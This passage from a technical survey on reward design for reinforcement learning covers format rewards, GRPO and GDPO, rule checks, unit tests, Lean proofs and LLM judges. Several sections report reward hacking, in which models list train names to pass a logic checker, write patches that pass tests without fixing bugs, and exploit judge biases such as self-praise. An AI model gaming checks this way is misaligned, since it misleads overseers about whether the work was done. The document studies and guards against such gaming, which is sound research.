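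This gate still rewards some empty outputs. If a page has no tables, formulas or pictures, an output that also has none gets full marks for all three. On a page of plain text, a single well-formed text element in the wrong place can therefore earn 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.45, while an unreadable output earns 0. A builder can find such unearned rewards by scoring a few outputs that are valid but deliberately worthless.

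### How a small validity bonus can dominate a group

Suppose the policy answers the example invoice eight times. None of the outputs has correct content, but four are valid. If validity adds 0.2 to the reward, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.1, so each valid output gets an advantage of +1 and each invalid one gets −1. With a bonus of 1.0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are the same. The size of the bonus doesn't affect the update here because only validity varies in this group and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With a gate, all eight outputs score 0, and the policy learns nothing from them.

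The size of the bonus starts to matter when the content scores differ. Suppose one of the four valid outputs now has a content score of 0.5:

| Output | Advantage with a gate | Bonus of 0.2 | Bonus of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, content score 0.5 (one output) | +2.65 | +2.41 | +1.61 |
| Valid, nothing correct (three outputs) | −0.38 | +0.17 | +0.75 |
| Invalid (four outputs) | −0.38 | −0.73 | −0.96 |

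A bonus gives the policy a signal before it can extract anything correctly, but it also reinforces valid outputs with no correct content. If invalid outputs earn 0, such an empty output has a positive advantage whenever

$$b \times (\text{share of invalid outputs}) > \text{average content score of the group}$$

As the policy learns to write valid JSON, the left side shrinks towards zero. Empty outputs then score below the group average whenever any output in the group gets some of the content right. The bonus does lasting harm if the policy is producing only empty outputs by then.

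This can happen if real attempts fail validation more often than empty outputs do. Suppose an attempt to list everything on a long invoice passes validation 60% of the time, with an average content score of 0.1 when it passes. If valid outputs get a bonus of 0.2, the attempt's average reward is 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.18. The short, entirely wrong output shown earlier is always valid and gets 0.20, so training favours it. With a bonus of 0.1, the attempt averages 0.12 and the wrong output gets 0.10, so training favours the attempt.

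Some published reward functions give substantial credit to outputs with no correct content. Hu and Wu add up weighted scores for valid JSON, required keys, markdown formatting and content, then subtract a small penalty for unsuitable length. With their weights, an output with no correct content can score 2.4 out of 2.9. Agarwal and colleagues average the share of matching fields with the similarity in length between the output and the reference, so an output of the right length scores about 0.5 even if every value is wrong.

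Selecting training examples by how much their rewards vary can also be misleading, since a page may seem informative only because some of its answers fail to parse. Chen and colleagues sampled several answers per page before training and dropped pages whose rewards were nearly equal, very high or very low. To account for parsing failures, they also measured the variation among valid answers alone.

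### Adding several rewards together

GRPO normalises only the total reward, so adding scores together can hide differences between them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If one answer fails both tests, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one or both. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, points out that a reward with a wide spread can also outweigh the others.

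The proposed remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

Here, r with indices k and i is the kth reward of answer i, and w is the weight of that reward. The algorithm then normalises the sums across the whole batch, so adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

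GDPO also restores the effect of a small weight. In the first group of eight outputs above, a validity weight of 0.2 gives advantages of +0.2 and −0.2 before the batch step. In another group, where content varies and has a weight of 1, the advantages are around 1 in size. The batch step rescales both groups by the same factor, so validity keeps its smaller influence. But if every group in the batch varies only in validity, the batch step brings the advantages back to +1 and −1, and the small weight has no effect.

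Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, with one reward for the format and another for the correctness of the calls. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Right format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

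The gains over GRPO were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. The third row shows that a policy can learn the content without learning the format at all if the reward function scores them separately. In this experiment, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. With a gate, correct calls in the wrong format would have earned no reward. Other researchers have since adopted GDPO, for example to train the search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

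With GDPO, the policy still learns the easiest reward first. Liu and colleagues also trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. With both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the length reward's weight to 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly made this more frequent.

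Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the GDPO-trained model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. An invoice reward could likewise give credit for preferences such as brevity or key order only if the content is correct. It cannot make parsing conditional on content, because the program has to parse the output before it can score the fields.

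### Results of reinforcement learning on structured output

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved the validity of structured output but has improved the content much less. The table gives percentages for models with and without reinforcement learning. The rows for Hu and Wu and for the last Feng model use supervised fine-tuning as the baseline.

| Study and model | Valid without RL | Valid with RL | Content without RL | Content with RL |
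|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.2 3B | 28.5 | 72.5 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B | 36.5 | 79.7 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Hu and Wu, Qwen3-4B | 72.1 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 84.5 |
| Feng and colleagues, 3B model | 58.7 | 72.0 | 45.6 | 47.1 |
| Feng and colleagues, fine-tuned 3B model | 85.8 | 86.6 | 56.5 | 56.9 |

Lu and colleagues achieved the largest gains, but their task had no document to read. The model received a schema and had to write any JSON that fitted it, and in some tests the JSON also had to include a prescribed string. The results show that a policy can learn to follow complicated schemas without reference answers, but not whether it would extract data more accurately.

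Their reward function uses a graded validator that returns the share of tokens that are correct, because a pass-or-fail test gave too little signal when one wrong character could invalidate a long output. If the text does not parse, the program splits it at the error, pads it with control characters and checks the rest. In a short comparison with the 3B model, training with a pass-or-fail validator raised the success rate from 28.5% to 31.2%, and training with the graded validator raised it to 35.6%. Using the pass-or-fail validator but letting the model write comments about the structure before each field raised it to 44.9%.

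A graded validator gives almost full marks to a long output with one missing bracket, although accounting software could not read it. This makes the validator more useful for starting training than for judging the finished model.

Hu and Wu removed parts of their reward one at a time. Without the validity reward, the share of valid JSON fell from 92.1% to 68.3%. Without the reward for required keys, the share of outputs with the right structure fell from 89.7% to 45.6%. The content score stayed between 83.0 and 85.0 throughout, compared with 84.5 for the full reward. The fully trained model's remaining failures were usually valid JSON with wrong values. The paper has errors, including a wrong expansion of the name GRPO and two different baseline figures for the same test, so only its large differences deserve much weight.

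The experiment by Feng and colleagues is the closest to reading invoices. Reinforcement fine-tuning raised the share of valid outputs by 13.3 percentage points but the share of correct fields by only 1.5, even though the reward depended mainly on the fields. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 14,000 examples did better on both, with 81.3% valid outputs and 54.9% correct fields. The researchers suspect that the 3-billion-parameter model could not learn much from its own attempts, whereas the supervised examples came from much stronger models.

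Even a well-designed content score may bring only a small gain after supervised fine-tuning. The Stockmark model's overall score rose from 86.60 to 87.67. Nearly all of that gain came from formulas, while its score for tables fell slightly. The narrow reward also lowered the model's average accuracy on questions about Japanese documents, from 84.4% to 82.5%.

In a similar comparison for programming, Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors to rewards for passing tests and for brevity. With GRPO, the share of faulty programs fell on all four test sets, including a drop from 14.1% to 3.9% on one of them. The change in the share of tests passed ranged from −0.7 to +2.4 percentage points.

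### When a format reward is worth adding

Wan and colleagues found that their search agent did not need a format reward, since giving a small reward to wrong answers in the right format had almost no effect on accuracy. Jayadas and colleagues added a minimum reward for the right format to F1, and it also made little difference.

This is consistent with the large effects that Hu and Wu measured. The search agent's reward already had a format gate, which gave 0 to any answer outside the required tags. The agent also started from a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, which could presumably produce the format often enough to learn from the gate. The finding comes from one model trained for at most 320 steps, and a weaker model or a more complicated schema might still need a bonus.

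For the invoice model, a builder can choose between a gate and a bonus by sampling answers from the starting policy. If 50% are valid, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain no valid answer, so a gate loses almost no training signal. If 5% are valid, about 66% of groups will contain none, and with a gate the policy learns nothing from them. Supervised fine-tuning on a few examples or constrained decoding can raise the share of valid answers without rewarding empty outputs. If neither is possible, a bonus of around 0.1 for validity can help until most answers are valid, when the builder can remove it.

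Fixing small format errors may not require training. When Wan and colleagues used a program to repair malformed tool calls at test time, and told the agent about errors the program could not fix, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 71.1%. Using the same procedure during training brought no meaningful improvement.

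## Rule-based checks and unit tests

A rule-based check tests a property that every right answer must have, such as line items that add up to the total, a summary of under 100 words or a program that passes its tests. It doesn't need a complete reference answer, so it suits tasks where references are hard to produce or where many different answers are right. However, wrong answers can have the same property, so these checks often accept them, whereas comparisons with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers.

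### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A test of a necessary condition produces no false negatives, because every right answer meets the condition. A test of a sufficient condition produces no false positives, because every answer that meets the condition is right. Most rules test conditions that are at best necessary. For example, every right answer must follow the schema, but many wrong answers follow it too.

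Suppose the invoice model also returns the tax, and the reward function tests whether the line items and the tax add up to the total. The amounts are in euros:

| Output | Chairs | Lamps | Tax | Total | Passes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 200 | 190 | 1,190 | Yes |
| One amount misread | 800 | 100 | 190 | 1,190 | No |
| Same mistake, total changed to fit | 800 | 100 | 190 | 1,090 | Yes |
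| Lamps left out, tax and total changed to fit | 800 | none | 152 | 952 | Yes |
| Two amounts swapped | 200 | 800 | 190 | 1,190 | Yes |

The rule rejects the second output, which has one mistake, and accepts the third, which has two. If both appear in the same group, training favours the third, and the policy learns to adjust the total instead of reading the amounts more accurately.

The rule becomes much stricter if the program also checks the output's total against the true total, taken for instance from the bank payment. The third and fourth outputs then fail, but the last output still passes, as would a single line item for 1,000 euros.

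On some invoices, a faithful copy fails the rule, while one with figures altered to fit it passes. This can happen when a delivery charge or deposit appears outside the line items, or when the document itself contains arithmetic mistakes, as did a few of the receipts that Hemmer and colleagues relabelled.

### A logic checker that rewarded lists of cases

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studied a check of this kind on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

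The checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that it labels every train correctly. It doesn't compare the answer with a reference, because many differently worded rules can be right. Every correct rule passes this test, but so does an answer that just lists the eastbound trains ("train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound"). Some models wrote such lists openly. Others wrote something that looked like a rule but only named individual cars, for example "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

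To detect these lists, the researchers checked each answer a second time, with all the trains and cars renamed but their colours and other attributes unchanged. A real rule still passes this check, but a list of the old names fails. The table shows results for the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score the original checker would give.

| Model | Solved with a rule | Passed only with the original names | Score from the original checker |
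|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 puzzle (0.4%) | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 (24%) | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 (7%) | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 (74%) | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 (3%) | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano would rank first among these models under the original checker, although it found a rule for only 3% of the puzzles. Models also took the shortcut more often on harder puzzles and when they reasoned for longer.

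Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, since it never appeared in the others. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards never took the shortcut. The one that did, Olmo 3.1, had received more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3.

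Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and the other by the stricter one. In the run with the original checker, the rewards computed by both checkers rose together until about step 250. The original reward then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of a possible 10 by the end. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The experiment covers one type of puzzle and one model, with a single run per checker.

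Renaming doesn't rule out every kind of list, because a rule that described each eastbound train by its complete set of attributes would pass both checks. Testing the rule on new trains would usually catch this. For the invoice task, a similar safeguard would be to ask for an extraction script and run it on a second invoice with the same layout but different values, where a script that always returns 1,190 euros would fail.

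### Word limits and other checkable instructions

Short programs can check whether an answer follows many instructions about form, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A good answer also has to do what the user asked, which these programs do not check.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) added such constraints to ordinary requests and trained models with GRPO to satisfy them. The table shows how this changed an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. IFEval tests 25 types of constraint also used in training, IFBench tests 58 new types, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

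| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The model became much better at following constraints, including unfamiliar ones, but its answers got worse. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit and also required certain words, a minimum length and highlighted sections. The model's answer just repeated the required words in bold.

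To counter this, the researchers added a reward model that scored how well each answer responded to the prompt. An answer that satisfied the constraints gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the general quality. They describe the loss in instruction following as slight, but the combined reward kept only 4.5 points of the 19.1-point gain on IFBench. Part of that loss may be due to shorter training, since this run lasted 1,100 steps and a typical run in the study lasted about 2,000.

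*VerIF* (2025) also found that code checks alone are not enough. Its reward combines them with an LLM judge. Without the judge, the trained model's score fell from 72 to 59 on CFBench, another instruction-following test, and from 84.5 to 74.7 on IFEval. The drop on IFEval is surprising because code can check every constraint in that test.

A policy may also learn a narrower skill than the builder intended. Pyatkin and colleagues found that a model trained with numerical limits outside the test range did worse than one trained within it. For example, the limits might be 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range alone, so a builder should vary the numbers in such rules widely.

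### Unit tests and their coverage

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the tests are correct, every correct program passes them, but a program that fails on untested inputs may pass too. Suppose the policy writes a script to extract line items from invoices, and all three test invoices have two items. A script that reads only the first two items of any invoice would pass.

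Researchers first treated this as a problem for benchmarks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs by prompting a language model and by modifying existing inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by up to 28.9%. A selection 47 times smaller than the full set was about as effective, so coverage matters more than the number of tests.

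Weak tests in a reward function also affect what the model learns. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a checker that runs only the tests visible to the policy can reward code that does not perform the task. The policy must not be able to alter the checker, however good the tests are.

### How often code environments accept wrong programs

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests for larger programming tasks accept wrong solutions. Most of the audit used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each bug, the model has to write a patch (a change to the project's code) that passes the project's tests. Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass without fixing the bug. He then ran the patches that passed alongside the official fix and counted a task as weak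 if any of them behaved differently from the fix.

When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) were weak. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Both models saw part of the official fix, which a policy would not see, and without it the rate for Sonnet 5.5 fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the official fix may still be acceptable. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the rates when the models saw part of the fix are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. In three other tasks, the only patches that passed turned out to be right, so comparing them with the official fix also prevented false alarms.

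These rates come from models that set out to find gaps in the tests. To see how often wrong patches pass without such an attempt, Rajan examined the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. He ran 873 patches that had passed their tests but differed from the official fix, and 19.4% gave a different result from that fix on an input described in the bug report. A language model reviewed these cases and judged 60 patches, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong. Reviews by other models put the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the labels. One wrong patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. In a newer dataset from Nvidia, the rate was 2.3%.

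Adding tests written by a language model can make the reward worse. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the official fix, so using them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. An LLM judge that assessed whether tests would block the incorrect patches was also unreliable. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, only 31 were right.

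The repair runs cost $2.13 to $5.57 in model calls for 11 tasks. Only eight of the tasks needed repair, and execution confirmed success on at most two. Gupta and Joshi cite a higher figure, 9 of 11 tasks repaired, from an earlier version of the audit that relied on the judge's verdicts.

Repair worked much better when Rajan kept a new test only if the official fix passed it and the known wrong patch failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM data. But this method can only close gaps that someone has already found. For SWE-bench Pro V2, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks, about 50 minutes per task, and Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

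Tests can also be too strict and reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found this problem in at least 59.4% of them.

### Why leaky tests did little harm in one experiment

Tests that accept wrong programs do not always damage training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied their effect on MBPP, which has about three tests per problem. EvalPlus provides about 105 additional tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward and five used the additional tests, with everything else the same. Zhang registered the main comparison and its criteria in advance.

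The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 new problems, scored with the additional tests, the models trained on the original tests were 0.20 points worse. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set.

This does not show that the leaks were harmless, because accuracy rose by less than 3 points with either set of tests, and a loss of 0.74 points would be roughly a third of the whole improvement. Zhang also examined all 2,821 apparent false positives, the programs that had passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because the additional tests were faulty.

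Still, the tests accepted enough wrong programs to distort training if the policy had learned to produce more of them. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive according to the additional tests. But the share of false positives did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in runs with two other small models. On most of the problems with persistent leaks, the models already produced the same kinds of wrong output before training, so training with the leaky tests mostly left existing mistakes uncorrected.

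Whether the same mistake earns rewards on many problems probably explains the contrast with the train puzzles. Listing the eastbound trains earns a reward on every puzzle, so a reward on one makes the policy more likely to use the same shortcut on the next. The word "python" in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues worked the same way. In Zhang's experiment, each weak set of tests let through different mistakes, so a program that wrongly passed one problem gave the policy nothing to reuse on another. Even on the problem with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different.

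The tests also remained accurate on most problems. On those that had shown no leaks before training, only 2.1% of accepted programs were false positives, compared with 45.9% on the leaky ones. The tests therefore had a positive J overall, and in that case the analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts slower learning but no reversal.

The result may not hold for stronger models or longer tasks. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions. In Rajan's audit, the stronger model found gaps in more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one, so a stronger policy may find more gaps during training too. The train puzzles also showed no gap for the first 250 steps.

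Better tests are useful even when they do not improve the policy, because they make the training reward a more accurate measure of its ability. They may not be needed for every problem, since 18 of the 250 problems in Zhang's experiment accounted for about half of the false positives.

### Formal proofs

Formal proof checking is the strictest kind of rule-based check. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from its assumptions. But someone first has to translate the problem into a formal statement, and the kernel cannot check whether that statement means what its author intended.

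*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such mismatches in five collections of Lean problems. Its programs scanned about 10,000 problems across 13 versions of these collections, raised 4,833 warnings, and proved that 398 of these were real faults. Neither the warning count nor the fault count gives an error rate, because the versions overlap and many warnings are harmless.

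Some translations leave out a condition. The formal version of one linear algebra exercise omits the restriction to finite-dimensional spaces, so a proof has to cover infinite-dimensional spaces as well. Others drop part of the task, such as the question of when an inequality becomes an equality. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero gives 0. In another problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion was trivial to prove.

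Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults and gave both versions to two theorem-proving models. Neither model solved any of the original versions, which were impossible to prove, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores because they are easier to prove. The paper describes how an AI system, Aristotle, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a formal version weaker than he had meant.

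If the same statements serve as training tasks, the policy learns nothing from an unprovable one. A statement with contradictory assumptions is more harmful because it rewards the policy for finding the contradiction instead of doing the mathematics. The risk is greater when a program translates each answer into Lean. Gupta and Joshi cite one such system with a precision of 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong even though they passed a proof check.

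The software around the kernel can fail too. At least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed only because of a bug in older versions of Lean. A builder can use a current version of Lean to avoid known bugs and have it list the axioms each proof relies on.

Checking the meaning of a statement is harder to automate. On a test set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. A model can therefore narrow down which statements to review, but someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to compare those statements with the original problems.

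## Scoring by an LLM judge

An LLM judge can recognise right answers in wordings nobody listed in advance and can score work that has no checker, such as medical advice. But judges tend to err by accepting bad answers, and a policy can often learn what makes them do so.

Suppose the invoice model also has to write a short note about anything the accountant should know. The example invoice, dated 4 March, offers a 2% discount for payment within ten days, so a good note would be "Pay by 14 March to save 23.80 euros". Many other notes would be just as good, but exact match and F1 would score some of them too low.

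### Where judges do better than rules

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with the rule-based checker Math-Verify on 2,000 answers, one right and one wrong for each of 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. At least two people labelled each answer. The judges saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to score. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for each type of answer.

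| Checker or judge | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8 | 89.8 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 92.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.9 |

Math-Verify is almost useless for answers in words, since a coin toss would score 50%. The comparison slightly understates what rules can do, because a few lines of code written for multiple-choice questions would do much better on those. But even a small judge can often determine whether two sentences mean the same thing, which no simple rule can do. This is probably also why a judge was a better reward than F1 for the search agent that Wan and colleagues trained.

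### With or without a reference answer

A judge that has a reference answer only needs to decide whether two answers agree, but without one it has to work out the right answer itself. When Yan and colleagues removed the references from the prompt, 11 of 12 judges lost between 5.6 and 19.0 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Half of the answers in this test are right, so J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, and Qwen3-32B's J fell from 0.92 to 0.58.

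As a policy improves during training, its mistakes may become harder for an LLM judge to notice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

The reference can be a short list of facts rather than a complete model answer. For the invoice note, it could list a 2% discount, a deadline of 14 March and a saving of 23.80 euros.

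### One overall score or a rubric

A judge can give one score for the whole answer, or it can check a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

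A rubric for the invoice note might contain an essential criterion (mentions the discount), an important one (gives the deadline) and a pitfall (states only terms that appear on the invoice). A note that gives the discount and deadline but invents a late fee would score 1.7 / 2.6 = 0.65. A note that gives the discount and invents nothing but omits the deadline would score 1.9 / 2.6 = 0.73.

Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum, but it is harder to see why an answer got its score. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested the models on 1,000 others.

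| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no reference | 23.9% |
| Overall score with a reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference alone added 7.8 points, and a rubric written without a reference added 8.1. Combining them added 12.0 points, less than the sum of the separate gains, so their benefits partly overlap. The paper describes even the weakest rubric as significantly better than scoring with a reference, but a gap of 0.3 points is too small to support that.

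GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation. Training with rubrics improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training with an overall score given without a reference, but some of this gain may reflect the judge's biases. The relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that science test is multiple-choice and has fixed answers.

Writing one rubric for all prompts saves effort but gave worse results. General criteria such as "contains correct information" do not specify which facts matter for a particular question.

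### Binary or graded verdicts

If there is a reference answer, a binary verdict is usually enough. A supplier's name, for example, is either right or wrong. For open-ended text, a graded score gives the policy something to learn from when no answer is fully satisfactory. But a judge may give two equally good answers a 7 and an 8, and GRPO can turn small differences within a group into large advantages. A rubric with yes-or-no criteria is a reasonable compromise, since each verdict is simple and the total is still graded.

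In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the judge score answers from 0 to 9 and used the average score, weighted by the judge's probabilities, as the reward. If the judge gives a probability of 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the reward is 7.4. This separates answers that would otherwise tie, but it also rewards any wording that shifts the judge's probabilities slightly toward a higher score.

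A judge also compared answers in pairs, and each answer's reward was its share of wins against the rest of the group. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so this takes far more computation than scoring the eight answers separately, and training took about six times as long.

### One judge or several

A panel of judges seems safer than a single one, but only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

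$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved.

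Kohli did not train a policy with these panels. If the result carries over to training, a builder with labelled examples should use them to choose the best judge instead of paying for nine. A panel may still stop the policy from exploiting a flaw that only one judge has, but the policy could exploit any error that most of the judges share.

### Why training raises a judge's bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score for an answer y to a prompt x as

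$$\text{score}(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here, r_true is the true quality of the answer, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as higher scores for long or flattering answers, and ε is random noise.

The policy cannot learn to raise the noise, because the noise does not depend on the answer. Quality and bias both depend on it, and the training algorithm receives only their sum. Suppose eight invoice notes are equally good, but two include praise for their own accuracy and the judge scores them 0.1 higher for it. Without noise, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they were the only right answers in the group. Noise would reduce this advantage on average but not remove it.

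Adding praise is also easier than reading invoices more accurately, so the bias term can keep growing after quality has stopped improving. As the policy's answers improve and become closer in quality, bias accounts for more of the remaining differences in their scores.

To observe this process, Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using a judge with a known bias. They created the bias with a second judge that added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The table shows the training step at which the policy began to exploit each bias.

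| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | not exploited | 68 |
| A particular structure | 301 | not exploited |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |

Policies generally found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training then reinforced both together. Most biases spread quickly once found. The exception was the particular structure, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when asked to.

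On HealthBench, training without an added bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. An evaluation by another judge can miss such damage. In the instruction-following experiments, the model trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on IFBench, which code scores, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without it. On Arena-Hard, which an LLM judge scores, the biased model scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

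The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. It reads only the prompts, rubrics, answers and scores, and compares early answers with late ones to find features that have spread. It detected the problem in all six exploited runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that assessed each step separately missed three of the six. The comparison included no runs without exploitation, so it does not show how often the agent raises false alarms. Natural biases may also be weaker than the artificial bonus and harder to tell apart.

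### How accurate a judge has to be

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four different judges as the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with 81% accuracy or less on VerifyBench made the model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.

This is a useful guide but not a precise limit. It rests on one small policy and four judges, with accuracies of 61%, 81%, 92% and 95%, so no judge between 81% and 92% was tested. An accuracy of 81% on VerifyBench corresponds to a J of 0.62. If the errors were random, a policy should still improve with such a judge, only more slowly, so the judge's errors were probably systematic, or it was less accurate on this policy's answers than on the test.

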